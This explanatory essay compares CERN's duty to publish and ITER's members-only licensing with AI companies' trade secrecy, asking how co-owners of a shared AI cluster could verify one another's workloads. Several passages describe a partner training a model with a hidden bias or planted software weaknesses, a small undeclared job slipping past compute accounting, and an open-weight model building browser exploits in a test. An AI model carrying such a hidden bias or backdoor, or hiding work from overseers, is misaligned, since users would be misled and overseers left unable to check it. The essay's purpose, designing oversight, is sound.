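# Open science at CERN and ITER, trade secrecy in frontier AI, and oversight among partners in a shared AI cluster

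## What partners in a shared AI cluster would need to know about one another

A frontier AI cluster is a network of thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, that can work together on one computation. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, an American company that builds such systems, was using computing power equal to an estimated 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common accelerator. This is the median estimate in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's hardware.

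States and firms that cannot afford a leading AI cluster alone might buy one together. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose that mid-sized economies pool their computing in this way. By their rough projection, the price of the leading cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to more than $20 billion in 2028. They cite international projects such as CERN and ITER as models but concede that multinational frontier AI has no direct precedent.

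AI companies already run work on their rivals' machines. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which has its own AI division, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Tenants have little claim to know what other tenants are doing, but a co-owner has a stronger one, because it helped pay for the whole cluster and may have to answer for what happens on it. AI companies guard nearly everything about their work as a trade secret, however, so it is unclear whether co-owners could show one another enough to make their mutual oversight useful.

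A workload is any job that runs on the cluster. In training, the chips make a model by processing enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, separates pretraining, which produces a raw model that can predict text, from reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches the model to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant. In inference, the chips run the finished model to answer each user's request.

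Training and inference place different demands on a cluster. The cost of inference grows with the number of users, whereas training takes one huge, concentrated outlay however many people use the result. Abecassis and colleagues give this as the economic reason to pool computing. In practice a cluster does both, along with many experiments. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. An overseer would therefore face many jobs of all sizes, in a mix that changes from week to week.

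### An example with three partners

Suppose that partners A, B and C own 40%, 35% and 25% of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. All the figures in this example are illustrative, though the size is realistic: the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least that many AI chips each. Let each chip perform 10¹⁵ arithmetical operations a second at its peak, roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of the peak. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, and in that time the whole cluster performs

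100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

Suppose B uses 1,000 of the chips, 1% of the machine, for a job it tells no one about. Over the same 90 days, that job would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Computing in the example, over 90 days | Operations | A real training run for comparison | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
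| A's share (40,000 chips) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ |
| B's share (35,000 chips) | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | | |
| C's share (25,000 chips) | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | | |
| Hidden 1% (1,000 chips) | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | Llama-3 70B, Yi Lightning | just under 10²⁵ |

xAI's Grok 4 was the largest training run known to Epoch AI as of September 2026, and the example cluster would need nearly five months to repeat it. A frontier model can take far less computation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. On those numbers, A or B could train such a model in 90 days using only its own share of the cluster, and C could do the same in about 116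 days.

The figure has already troubled people who hoped to govern AI by counting chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that it includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining, and worried that clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough for dangerous work. A reply pointed out that McCandlish spoke of "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

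The hidden 1% comes to only about a third of the computing used to train Llama-3 70B or Yi Lightning, both of which Epoch AI places just below 10²⁵ operations. If B's job ran uninterrupted for about 290 days, it would reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulation of large developers' models should start. McCandlish also attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms rather than more computing. If he is right, the same 1,000 chips can train a better model every year.

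### What a workload gives away

A workload contains several kinds of secrets, which do not all belong to the same people. The code contains the algorithms, meaning the model's design and training recipe. Much of the training data is public, but Abecassis and colleagues note that the most expensive part, which experts label and annotate, is usually privately held. The weights are the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. A workload also contains users' data, such as the questions people type into a chatbot and the documents they upload. A partner cannot simply agree to share this data with the others, because it belongs to the users.

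Leading developers protect their technical knowledge mainly as trade secrets and seldom patent it, because a patent would reveal the details. They also guard measurements such as pretraining loss, which measures how badly a raw model predicts text, so lower is better. The Chinese article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) explains that laboratories have treated the curve of this loss over time as some of their most sensitive information because it reflects the quality of a company's data work, its model designs and the efficiency of its algorithms. OpenAI broke with this custom in November 2026 by publishing its curve, and Anthropic followed two weeks later.

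Developers usually keep the number of operations in a training run secret too. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures would put it at some competitive disadvantage, but judged the subject important enough to justify this. So what companies treat as secret can change. In both cases, however, the company chose what to release and when, which is much easier for a company to accept than a request from a co-owner.

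The simplest tool of oversight is the workload declaration, in which a partner states what it runs, on how many chips, for how long and for what purpose. If B declares a training job on 30,000 chips for 60 days, A and C can estimate from those figures that training the model took about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A routine log entry would thus reveal to B's competitors a figure that most laboratories do not disclose.

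### What the partners would fear

Some misuse consists only of using too many chips. B might run on 40,000 chips when it owns 35,000. A or C will soon notice the missing capacity if the cluster is full, but they may never notice if chips often stand idle.

A cyberattack is much harder to spot by the amount of computing it uses. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an AI model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, $1,000 pays for 400 chip-hours, while the example cluster supplies 216 million in 90 days. A and C would still have good reason to care about such a small amount of computing, because the victim could trace the attack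 to a machine that they partly own.

One partner could also train a model that secretly serves its own interests. Suppose A trains a model that all three partners use in their ministries and companies. A could make it favour A's firms in its advice, or write software with weaknesses that A knows how to exploit. Abecassis and colleagues list similar risks in relying on foreign computing, where a provider might inject vulnerabilities, manipulate how a model behaves, or cut off access. They have outside suppliers in mind, but if A hosts the cluster on its territory and its staff maintain it, B and C are exposed to A in much the same way.

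From these fears follow the questions that oversight has to answer:

1. Who is running which workload?
2. On how many chips, and for how long?
3. For what purpose?
4. Is anything running that nobody has declared?

Counting chip-hours answers much of the second question and part of the fourth. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, outsiders check that the entries are true, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. If checked entries covered 99.5% of the example cluster's time, about 1.1 million chip-hours would remain unexplained. B's hidden job needs 2.2 million, so the register would rule it out. The register would not rule out the browser attack, which needs less than one two-thousandth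 of the unexplained hours. Scher and Thiergart had large training runs in mind, and the method suits those.

The purpose of a job is hard for partners to verify. A could truthfully describe its job as "training an assistant for public services" and still leave out that the assistant favours A. A model with a hidden bias can take as many chips and days to train as a model without one. Any trace of the bias would be in the training data, the code, the weights or the model's behaviour, and A has commercial reasons to keep most of that from B and C even if it has done nothing wrong.

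### Three kinds of openness

How much a partner loses by sharing information depends on who sees it. Under public openness, anyone may see the information. Under partner openness, all the partners may see it, but outsiders may not. Under inspector-only access, it goes to an oversight body whose staff answer to all the partners jointly, but not to the other partners.

People call all of these "transparency", which makes them hard to tell apart. Abecassis and colleagues hope to attract researchers who want AI projects grounded in transparency, but they propose mostly partner openness, in which members would share research findings with one another and have provisions for jointly developed industrial secrets. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* combines two kinds of openness. The company publishes figures, including some on how it allocates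 its computing, and plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

A recent case shows how inspector-only access works in practice. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. Under its approach to transparency, METR had the right to tell readers that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

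The inspectors in this case saw far more of the evidence than their readers did, and METR says that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Partners who rely on an oversight body would therefore be trusting its judgement as well as its honesty.

Under public openness, the whole industry can work out the size of B's model from its declared job of 30,000 chips, and under partner openness, A and C can. Under inspector-only access, the oversight body makes the calculation and tells A and C only that B stayed within its 35,000 chips. The partners could also combine these rules by publishing each partner's total use, sharing the stated purpose of each job among themselves, and leaving the code to inspectors.

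One position is that the partners should publish what they do, as CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, must publish its results. Another is that they should share knowledge only among themselves, as in ITER, the international fusion project, whose members license intellectual property to one another. Sceptics expect commercial secrecy to make oversight meaningless. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it, so a firm that shows its methods to rivals may lose that protection. A fourth position is that inspectors and technical checks could establish what runs on the cluster without exposing the secrets inside each workload.

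## The case for publishing openly, as CERN does

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). Under its second article, the laboratory does basic research and "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and its experimental and theoretical results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available".

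The founders could promise this because of the field they chose. Kowarski (1961), in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, recalls that governments after the war were ready to pay for atomic research, but that the subject also brought secrecy and made each country want to work alone. The physicists therefore chose high-energy physics, in which machines accelerate particles and smash them together. This field was close to uranium fission but separate from it. It involved few military secrets, but success in it could still help the national atomic programmes.

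The duty to publish binds only the laboratory. Under Article III, member states are expected to help exchange technical information, but none has to disclose anything if it considers doing so contrary to its security. Article II also sets no deadline for publication and does not define a result. CERN had to work out both for itself, which took about sixty years.

### How CERN carries out the duty

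In its early years CERN gave away more than the Convention asked for. In a notice at the front of Kowarski's account, CERN offers research institutions and manufacturers free use of any patentable invention described there, and reserves the right to oppose anyone who tries to patent it. Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web at CERN in 1989 so that scientists could share information. In 1993, according to a CERN anniversary history, the laboratory put the Web's source code into the public domain.

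Research papers took longer to open up because journals charged readers for them. Since 2014, CERN has required its authors to publish their peer-reviewed research articles open access, so that anyone can read them for free. The default licence also lets anyone reuse an article if they credit its authors, according to CERN's *Open Science Policies*. Much of the money for open-access publishing comes from SCOAP3, a consortium of more than 3,000 libraries, research agencies and funders in 48 countries, which pays publishers so that neither authors nor readers have to. About half of CERN's research output is published through SCOAP3, according to CERN's *Open-access mechanisms*.

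In a review of how it carries out its open-access policy, CERN reports that more than 96% of its articles from 2023 and 2024 are open. COKI, an outside project that tracks open access, puts the share at 75% for 2000 to 2023, most of which came before the policy. CERN was under a treaty obligation to publish throughout that period, but a quarter of its papers were available only to subscribers.

Data are harder to publish openly than papers. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's largest accelerator, collides protons inside detectors, each run by a separate collaboration of scientists. In December 2020 the four main collaborations unanimously endorsed a common policy that divides their data into four levels (CERN, 2020).

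| Level | Contents | Who gets it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peer-reviewed papers and additional data behind them | Everyone, on publication |
| 2 | Simplified samples for teaching | Everyone, on a schedule that each experiment sets |
| 3 | Calibrated collision data, with the simulations, software and documentation that research needs | Everyone; releases should begin within five years of the end of a run and be complete when the collaboration closes |
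| 4 | Raw signals from the detectors | Nobody as a rule; an experiment may release small samples |

In September 2022 CERN combined its rules on papers, data, software and hardware in a single Open Science Policy, which also covers research integrity, training and the way CERN assesses research. CERN promised to report on the policy every year. The first report (CERN, 2025), released in September 2025, covers compliance in each area of the policy during 2023 and 2024. When CERN released the first report of its Open Source Programme Office, it also announced that its teams had agreed to make software open source by default.

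### What CERN keeps closed

The raw data stay closed mainly because outsiders could not use them. In a talk on the policy, CERN (2023) explained that an LHC detector has millions of readout channels and that only people with long experience of the experiment can reconstruct particles from their signals. Even individual members of a collaboration have no general access to the raw data, which a central team processes for everyone. CERN typically releases a few petabytes of Level 3 data a year, while its store of LHC data has reached about an exabyte (a thousand petabytes).

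The collaborations also keep usable data to themselves for years, because they built the detectors and want the first chance at discoveries. An experiment may hold data back for longer if its members are still analysing them. CERN says that in March 2026 LHCb, one of the four collaborations, opened a service for data from the LHC's second run, which had ended more than seven years earlier. Rolf-Dieter Heuer, Director-General when the first releases began, admits that he hesitated at the time. He did not know when to release the data, and he feared that amateurs would produce eccentric results that CERN would then have to fight.

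Some of the secrecy at CERN makes its results more reliable. ATLAS and CMS are rival collaborations that use separate detectors on the same accelerator to look for many of the same particles. Each keeps unfinished results from the other so that, when both find a particle, neither finding has been influenced by the other. They announced the Higgs boson on the same day in July 2012. Rivals can therefore share a machine and keep secrets from each other, at least when both intend to publish eventually.

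CERN is also less generous with its inventions than it was in 1961. It now patents some of its technology and licenses it to companies. The Convention allows this because it requires CERN to publish its research results but has no rule about who may profit from an invention.

These exceptions would work differently in an AI laboratory. Raw detector signals are useless to outsiders, but anyone with enough chips can run a model's weights the day they are released. That makes the weights the most useful thing an open laboratory could publish and the most costly for a company to give away. A five-year delay, which does little harm in particle physics, would also defeat much of the purpose of publishing. If A trained a biased assistant in 2026 and published the evidence in 2031, B's ministries would have been taking the assistant's advice for years.

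### Why advocates want an open AI laboratory

Advocates of open science argue that openness lets other people check the work. Heuer says CERN released its data partly to inspire trust, by letting the public see how science is done. Partners in an AI cluster could gain considerably from openness, because the purpose of a job is the hardest thing for them to verify. If A had to publish the training data, code and weights of its assistant, B, C and any interested university could look for a bias towards A's firms. They might miss a bias that A had hidden well, but they would have far more evidence than A's word.

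Another hope is that no partner could use an open laboratory for secret ends. CERN's Convention guards against this by excluding military work and forbidding staff to take instructions from any government. Morten Irgens and Holger Hoos, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, stress this kind of independence. They argue in Science|Business, a publication on research policy, that CERN takes only public money to protect its decisions from private interests.

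Advocates also expect an open laboratory to attract talent. Irgens and Hoos recall that Europe's best physicists were leaving for the United States after the war, and they see the same happening now in AI. Researchers build their careers on what they publish, and the leading AI companies now publish much less than they once did, so a laboratory that promised publication would offer researchers something those companies do not.

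CERN's history only modestly supports this last argument. Kowarski describes young scientists who left secure posts for Geneva before the laboratory legally existed. He attributes CERN's early success to the ambition to build the largest machine possible, scientists' role in planning it, and a cheap first stage that could begin before the treaty was ready. He does not list the promise to publish among these causes. An AI laboratory that published everything but had few chips might struggle to recruit.

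### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

Many people have called for a "CERN for AI", but they have meant very different institutions. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, said she had proposed one. The Commission has since compared both its AI gigafactories and a programme of research grants to CERN. Irgens and Hoos reject these comparisons as a play on words. They want a treaty organisation with long-term public funding, a single main site and a governing body in which each country has one scientific and one political delegate.

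Irgens and Hoos name six features that made CERN succeed, and the duty to publish is not one of them. They emphasize independence, stable funding and a concentration of talent. A government laboratory could have all six features and still keep its models secret.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, uses the same name for a more commercial body. CFG's *CERN for AI* recommends openness "where responsible" and security "where necessary", and proposes one hub for researchers and up to five separate computing sites. Companies could put in money after rigorous screening and build on the laboratory's basic research. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The laboratory would cover part of this by licensing technology and renting out computing capacity.

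Both kinds of income are hard to reconcile with a duty to publish. A company will pay little for a licence to something it can download, so the laboratory would need to withhold some of its best work. Customers who rent computing time would bring their own secrets onto the machine, and the laboratory would face the same problem as partners A, B and C.

#### The European Future AI Initiative

The newest project of this kind, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), has funding. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes an open, non-profit research laboratory for projects that take too long for private investors and need too much computing for universities. The founders expect it to open in the second quarter of 2027,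 according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

EFAI starts with more than €1 billion, about a thirtieth of what CFG thinks a "CERN for AI" would need. Founding private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million over five years. The participating countries also plan to give it 100 million hours a year on public machines' GPUs, the most common kind of AI accelerator.

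That amount of time would keep about 11,400 chips running continuously. If they matched the chips in the example cluster, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. EFAI could then train one model the size of most of Anthropic's 2026 releases and would have less than a third of its computing left for experiments. Its founders seem to plan something else, since they speak of going beyond large language models.

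The founders say EFAI will rest on open science, but they also want it to produce a new generation of European start-ups. An earlier plan for what appears to be the same project had both aims. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, reported that the laboratory would do pre-product research and let new companies spin out of it. A start-up needs something its competitors lack, and if EFAI publishes a discovery at once, the start-up has little beyond the people who made the discovery. If EFAI waits until the start-up has filed a patent, it moves closer to ITER, whose members may delay publication for that reason.

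The private partners' rights will matter just as much. AMD sells chips, so it would benefit greatly from learning early which chip designs suit a new kind of model, even if EFAI published everything a year later. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* warned about the earlier plan that intellectual property in a project with several contributors would need careful management. EFAI also fails one of CAIRNE's tests outright, because most of the money pledged so far comes from companies.

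#### OpenEuroLLM and the agreement between CERN and Mistral

OpenEuroLLM, a joint project of European universities and companies to build language models in 35 languages, goes further towards full openness. It is led by the computational linguist Jan Hajič and Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the Finnish laboratory Silo AI. According to ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley*, the researchers promise to open the models, software, data and evaluations. Outsiders could then examine how the team made a model as well as how it behaves. Companies have joined on these terms, including Silo AI, which now belongs to AMD, and they can still earn money by adapting the finished models to particular industries.

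In October 2026, CERN signed a statement of intent with Mistral, a French AI company, to develop a "Large Physics Model". They plan to train it on billions of simulated proton collisions so that one model can identify particles, flag unexpected signals and help design future detectors. A chain of specialised programs now does much of this work.

Enrica Porcari, CERN's Chief Information Officer, said that the partners wanted AI capabilities that could serve all physicists "and be shared". The announcement contains no terms on publication or ownership. If CERN regards the weights as a result of its research, Article II would oblige it to make them generally available. Mistral already publishes the weights of its models, so it might readily agree to that but keep its training methods secret, which would leave physicists able to use the model but not to rebuild it.

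### Does openness help attackers?

CERN avoided the security problem by its choice of subject, because a measurement of the Higgs boson's mass is of no use to a criminal. An open AI laboratory cannot do the same, because a general-purpose AI model that can repair software can also help to break into it. The developers of GLM 5.3, the model that attacked Firefox, can no longer withdraw it because other people hold copies of its weights.

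CFG takes the danger seriously enough to want some research kept secret. It saw the earlier European plan as a place for security-sensitive and "dual-use" (both civilian and military) work. It also warned that such a laboratory would be a lucrative target for espionage. Openness helps in one way, because nobody needs to steal published work, but thieves would know that anything the laboratory still withheld was valuable.

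Supporters of openness can correctly reply that a published model also helps the people who repair software search for the same weaknesses. But repairs take time to reach users, and the attacks on Firefox exploited that gap. A short delay before publication would help here if the people making repairs get the model first and use the time. It would do little against a capability for which no repair exists.

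The laboratory could also publish most of its work and hold back what is dangerous, much as CERN treats its four levels of data differently. But if each partner decides for itself what is dangerous, as CERN's members do with their own information under Article III, partner A can cite security to hide a job that is merely profitable or embarrassing. The partners would do better to leave the decision to a joint body that sees everything, which means adding inspector-only access to a system built on publication.

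Publishing weights and methods of attack is a serious danger, but the danger is slight for most of what the partners need to oversee one another. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that A ran 30,000 chips for 60 days, or that A's assistant failed a test of political bias. Security is therefore a reason to keep some research closed, but not to hide who uses the cluster and how much.

### Hidden work beside published work

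A partner can publish excellent research and also use the same machine for something else. B could release a fully open model every year, with its data and code, while using its 1,000 hidden chips for work it never published. B's publications would be accurate, but A and C would still know nothing about the hidden job.

CERN hardly has this problem, mostly for reasons other than open publication. An accelerator can only accelerate particles, whereas AI chips that train a physics model can also be used to attack a browser. CERN's members also don't own separate shares of its machines. They pay for common programmes that their delegates approve in the Council, which also reviews the spending and publishes audited accounts. The staff who run the accelerators work only for CERN. A member state that wanted to run a secret experiment would need the help of hundreds of people from other countries.

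A rule that every job must lead to a publication would help a little. Public supercomputers in Europe already attach a similar condition to some of their free computing time. But most research computing, at OpenAI for example, goes to experiments, and few of those produce publishable results. If B published a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, it could say that it had used the remaining 5 × 10²⁵ in its 90-day share on failed experiments. A and C could not check this claim from the paper.

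The partners could close part of this gap by publishing the cluster's register of jobs along with the research. Outsiders could then compare the computing B used with the models it released, and ask about any large difference. A laboratory that gives its models away would lose little, but a company that sells access to them would reveal their size to its competitors. Someone would still have to inspect the machine to check that the register's entries were true.

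The partners could also allow only joint work on the cluster, as CERN does. A, B and C would then set one research programme, employ one staff and publish the results, and no partner would have private jobs for the others to worry about. EFAI could run its own laboratory this way. Firms and ministries that want a share of a cluster for their own products and users would have to find computing elsewhere, and the other partners could not see what they did there.

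## The case for sharing among members only, as ITER does

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members are the European Union (through its atomic energy community, Euratom), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. In November 2006 they signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union. ITER's members must share mainly with one another, whereas CERN must publish for everyone's benefit. Companies that work for ITER's members may keep some secrets.

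The members contribute to the reactor mainly by building parts of it. They supply about 90% of the machine this way, according to a lecture at the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026). The EU is responsible for five elevenths of the construction and each of the other members for one eleventh. Each member has an office called a Domestic Agency, which orders parts from companies and delivers them to the ITER Organization, the international body that builds and runs the reactor. A company that makes magnets or vacuum pumps for ITER may use methods it developed over decades for other customers. It would be unlikely to bid for the work if that meant giving those methods to its competitors.

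### What the members owe one another

Under Article 10 of the Agreement, the members and the ITER Organization must support the "widest appropriate dissemination" of what they create in the project. The Organization must publish its scientific results or otherwise make them widely available, but it may first wait a reasonable time so that inventors can apply for patents. In most countries, an inventor who publishes before applying loses the right to a patent. The Agreement sets no limit on the delay. ITER also releases some internal reports that scientists never submitted to a journal.

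An Annex to the Agreement covers inventions and know-how in detail. It separates background intellectual property, which a member or company developed before the Agreement took effect or outside the project, from generated intellectual property, which it creates in the course of the project. The creator may own what it generates, but it owes the other members a licence whose terms depend on how they want to use it:

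- For publicly sponsored fusion research, the licence is free and the owner can never revoke it.
- For commercial fusion, the owner may charge, but on terms no worse than it gives other customers.
- For uses outside fusion, the Annex only encourages the owner to make a deal.

According to ITER, Hyun-Kook Shin, an engineer at the Korean Domestic Agency, invented a clamp that lets one person assemble electrical converters, a job that used to take three. China's agency could use the clamp free of charge in its own public fusion research. A Chinese company building a commercial fusion plant could demand a licence but might have to pay for it. A Chinese maker of railway equipment would have no right to a licence.

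Members cannot ask for inventions they don't know about, so each must notify the others of what it generates and give details. Each must also keep records of the licences it grants and make these available to the rest. A member that leaves the project keeps the licences it already has. The members must agree unanimously on the rules for licensing to companies in non-member countries, so any member can block a proposal to make those rules more generous.

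### The exception for trade secrets

"All intellectual property is shared by the seven members", according to a slide from the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School lecture. This common summary of ITER's rules leaves out their treatment of trade secrets.

Background property stays with its owner. If a company builds a patented invention into a part, and ITER needs the invention to run or repair the machine, Article 4.2.2 of the Annex gives the other members a free licence for public research. The article expressly excludes know-how and trade secrets, which fall under two separate rules.

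Article 4.2.3 gives the ITER Organization a free licence to use a secret that it needs to build, run, maintain or repair the machine, or to meet regulators' requirements on safety and quality. The owner must mark the information as confidential and pass it on under a confidentiality arrangement. The Organization may use the information only for those purposes and must pay damages if it misuses it.

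The other members get much less. Under Article 4.2.4, the owner must use its "best efforts" either to sell them a licence for public fusion research or to sell them the part itself. If a Japanese company has a secret process for making superconducting cable, for example, the ITER Organization may read the instructions it needs to repair a coil. The Korean agency can expect to buy the cable at a fair price but may never learn how the company makes it.

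| Kind of property | ITER Organization | Other members, for public fusion research | Other members, for commercial fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated in the project | Free licence | Free licence | Licence on terms no worse than other customers get |
| Background, not secret | Free licence if the machine needs it | Free licence if the machine needs it | Best efforts to offer the part or a licence |
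| Background, trade secret | Free licence under confidentiality, for limited purposes | Best efforts to sell the part or a licence | Best efforts to offer the part or a licence |

The exception covers only trade secrets that a company brings to the project. The Annex has no such exception for those created during the project, so their owner must license them to the other members like any other generated property.

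Article 4.2.3 has the legal form of inspector-only access, but its drafters had engineers in mind. The article lets the ITER Organization use a confidential file to repair a coil, but not to show that a member has broken the rules. Article 20 requires members to use everything they receive or generate through ITER for peaceful purposes only, but the Agreement creates no inspectors to check this. Instead, members promise to take "appropriate measures" and to consult one another.

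The Management Assessor is ITER's closest equivalent to an inspector. Every two years the Council, in which all the members sit, appoints an assessor to judge whether the ITER Organization is well run. The assessor takes no instructions from anyone, has full access to the Organization's staff and records, reports only to the Council, and must follow the Organization's rules on confidential business information. Partners in an AI cluster could copy nearly all of this, but they would have to change what the assessor examines. ITER's assessor examines the joint organisation and has no power over what members do in their own laboratories and factories.

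The partners would also have to trust the people who see the secrets. ITER's staff, like CERN's, may not take instructions from any government. But about 63% of ITER's staff came from the EU in March 2026, while the EU contributes only 45% of the construction. A partner with a small share of an AI cluster might want a limit on how many inspectors come from the host country.

### How the rules work in practice

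A company must list its background intellectual property before it wins a contract. It does so on ITER's *Declaration of Background Intellectual Property* (2024), which discloses the property without transferring it. A company with nothing to declare must still sign and return the form. *Intellectual Property in the ITER Legal Framework* (Grammatico, 2013) explains that a Domestic Agency's contractor cannot start work and then announce that its reports contain trade secrets, because it must declare these and agree on them with the ITER Organization beforehand.

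The EU's Domestic Agency, Fusion for Energy, gives companies a strong reason to declare all their background intellectual property. Under its model contract, *Intellectual Property Provisions*, a company cannot claim ownership of any background that it failed to identify clearly. The company may add an item later only if it can justify the delay and the agency agrees. *Intellectual Property and Information Issues* (Sáez, 2010), by the agency's intellectual property officer, states the rule as "Everything which is not background is foreground", where "foreground" is the agency's term for generated property.

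A company can declare a secret without revealing it. Under Fusion for Energy's *Guide to filling in the background declaration*, the company states the nature of each item, its owner, how the law protects it and whether it is confidential. When the contract ends, the company declares its results, and the agency compares the two declarations to determine who owns what. The sample answers in the agency's *Foreground Declaration Form* include a component design marked as confidential, so a company can report a result and still restrict who reads it.

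The model contract also guards against a company making an invention during the project, concealing it, and patenting it after the contract ends. If the company applies for a related patent within 24 months without Fusion for Energy's agreement, the agency treats the invention as a result of the project unless the company can prove that it made the invention independently.

All members record their declarations in a shared database, which also holds licences and publications. Specialists from each Domestic Agency have met every year since 2009 to discuss it (Takano, 2016, *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property*). An internal board supervises the system, according to ITER's *Intellectual property*.

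The database held 33 records, and was growing faster, when ITER described it in an undated article, probably from about 2017. That is a small number for a project of this size after roughly a decade, perhaps because the work had produced few inventions or because companies were slow to declare them. Kijung Jung, who headed the Korean agency, said that companies needed training and incentives to share, and that the rules could be very unfamiliar to them. The number of records is also a poor measure of sharing, because a member can declare an invention that no other member ever uses.

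Under Article 25, members who disagree over who owns an invention or whether it is secret must consult one another. If that fails, either side can ask the chair of the Council to mediate. The chair must hold a meeting within 30 days and finish within another 60, but can only recommend a solution. The dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree.

### Three designs for a members-only AI project

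A members-only project gives states a reason to pay. If an AI laboratory publishes everything, companies in countries that paid nothing can use its models as freely as those in countries that paid billions. Abecassis and colleagues want the member states' companies to have guaranteed, cheap access to the joint models. These companies could then concentrate on adapting the models and building products, instead of each repeating the most expensive stage of training.

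Their blueprint leaves most of the terms to the founding members, who could share licensing rights equally or in proportion to what each contributes. But it proposes separate rules for existing (background) property and for what the partners create together, much as ITER's Annex does. AI companies seldom patent their methods, so if the partners copied the Annex word for word, most of what they brought to the project would fall under the exception for secrets, and the free licence for background property would cover very little.

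Partners could also contribute data without showing it to one another. Abecassis and colleagues point to work by French and British computing centres on federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a shared model. This would protect A's data, but B and C could not check whether A had chosen that data to bias the model in A's favour.

#### Belfield's allied partnership

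Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies. Belfield considers CERN and ITER poor models because they are scientific projects with little military use, and prefers the F-35 fighter programme. Allies in that programme belong to tiers based on how much they pay, and their tier affects what technology they receive and when. The American government would probably make the main decisions about the AI project after notifying or consulting the others. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them.

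The partners would have to tell one another when a large training run will happen, how long it will last, how much computing it needs and which datasets it uses, which is close to a workload declaration. Belfield argues that this makes a joint project less able than a national one to train a model in secret. The argument is convincing for a run that needs most of the cluster and staff from several countries. It is much less convincing for B's hidden job on 1,000 chips, which B's engineers could run alone.

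Belfield expects companies to join willingly only if they can profit. Under one option, licensed companies or agencies in each country would receive a finished model's weights and could adapt the model and sell access to it. Inspectors would watch these licensees to stop them from copying the weights or training dangerous abilities into the model, much as nuclear inspectors watch power stations that receive enriched uranium.

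The security Belfield describes, with windowless rooms, intrusive background checks and bans on personal devices, could drive researchers away. Secrecy can also keep mistaken beliefs from being corrected. During the Cold War, it contributed to American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. An AI project that hides its work from most of its own members could make similar mistakes about its rivals. A more basic problem for junior partners is that a host that runs all the security can watch everyone else, while they see only what it chooses to show them.

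#### The Centre for Future Generations' tiers

CFG proposes a European "CERN for AI" that would earn money from licences and computing rental. It would divide both members and research into tiers. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive research and services. In-house teams would do nearly all the sensitive work, with very little outside collaboration.

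CFG treats secrecy as an exception that needs a security reason. A research team that hid information without such a reason could lose its programme. The laboratory would release most models openly at first. As the dangers grew, it would license the weights only to vetted companies in return for funding. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own machines and let customers use them from there. Companies would advise the laboratory but not govern it. The members could expel a state that passed on technology without permission.

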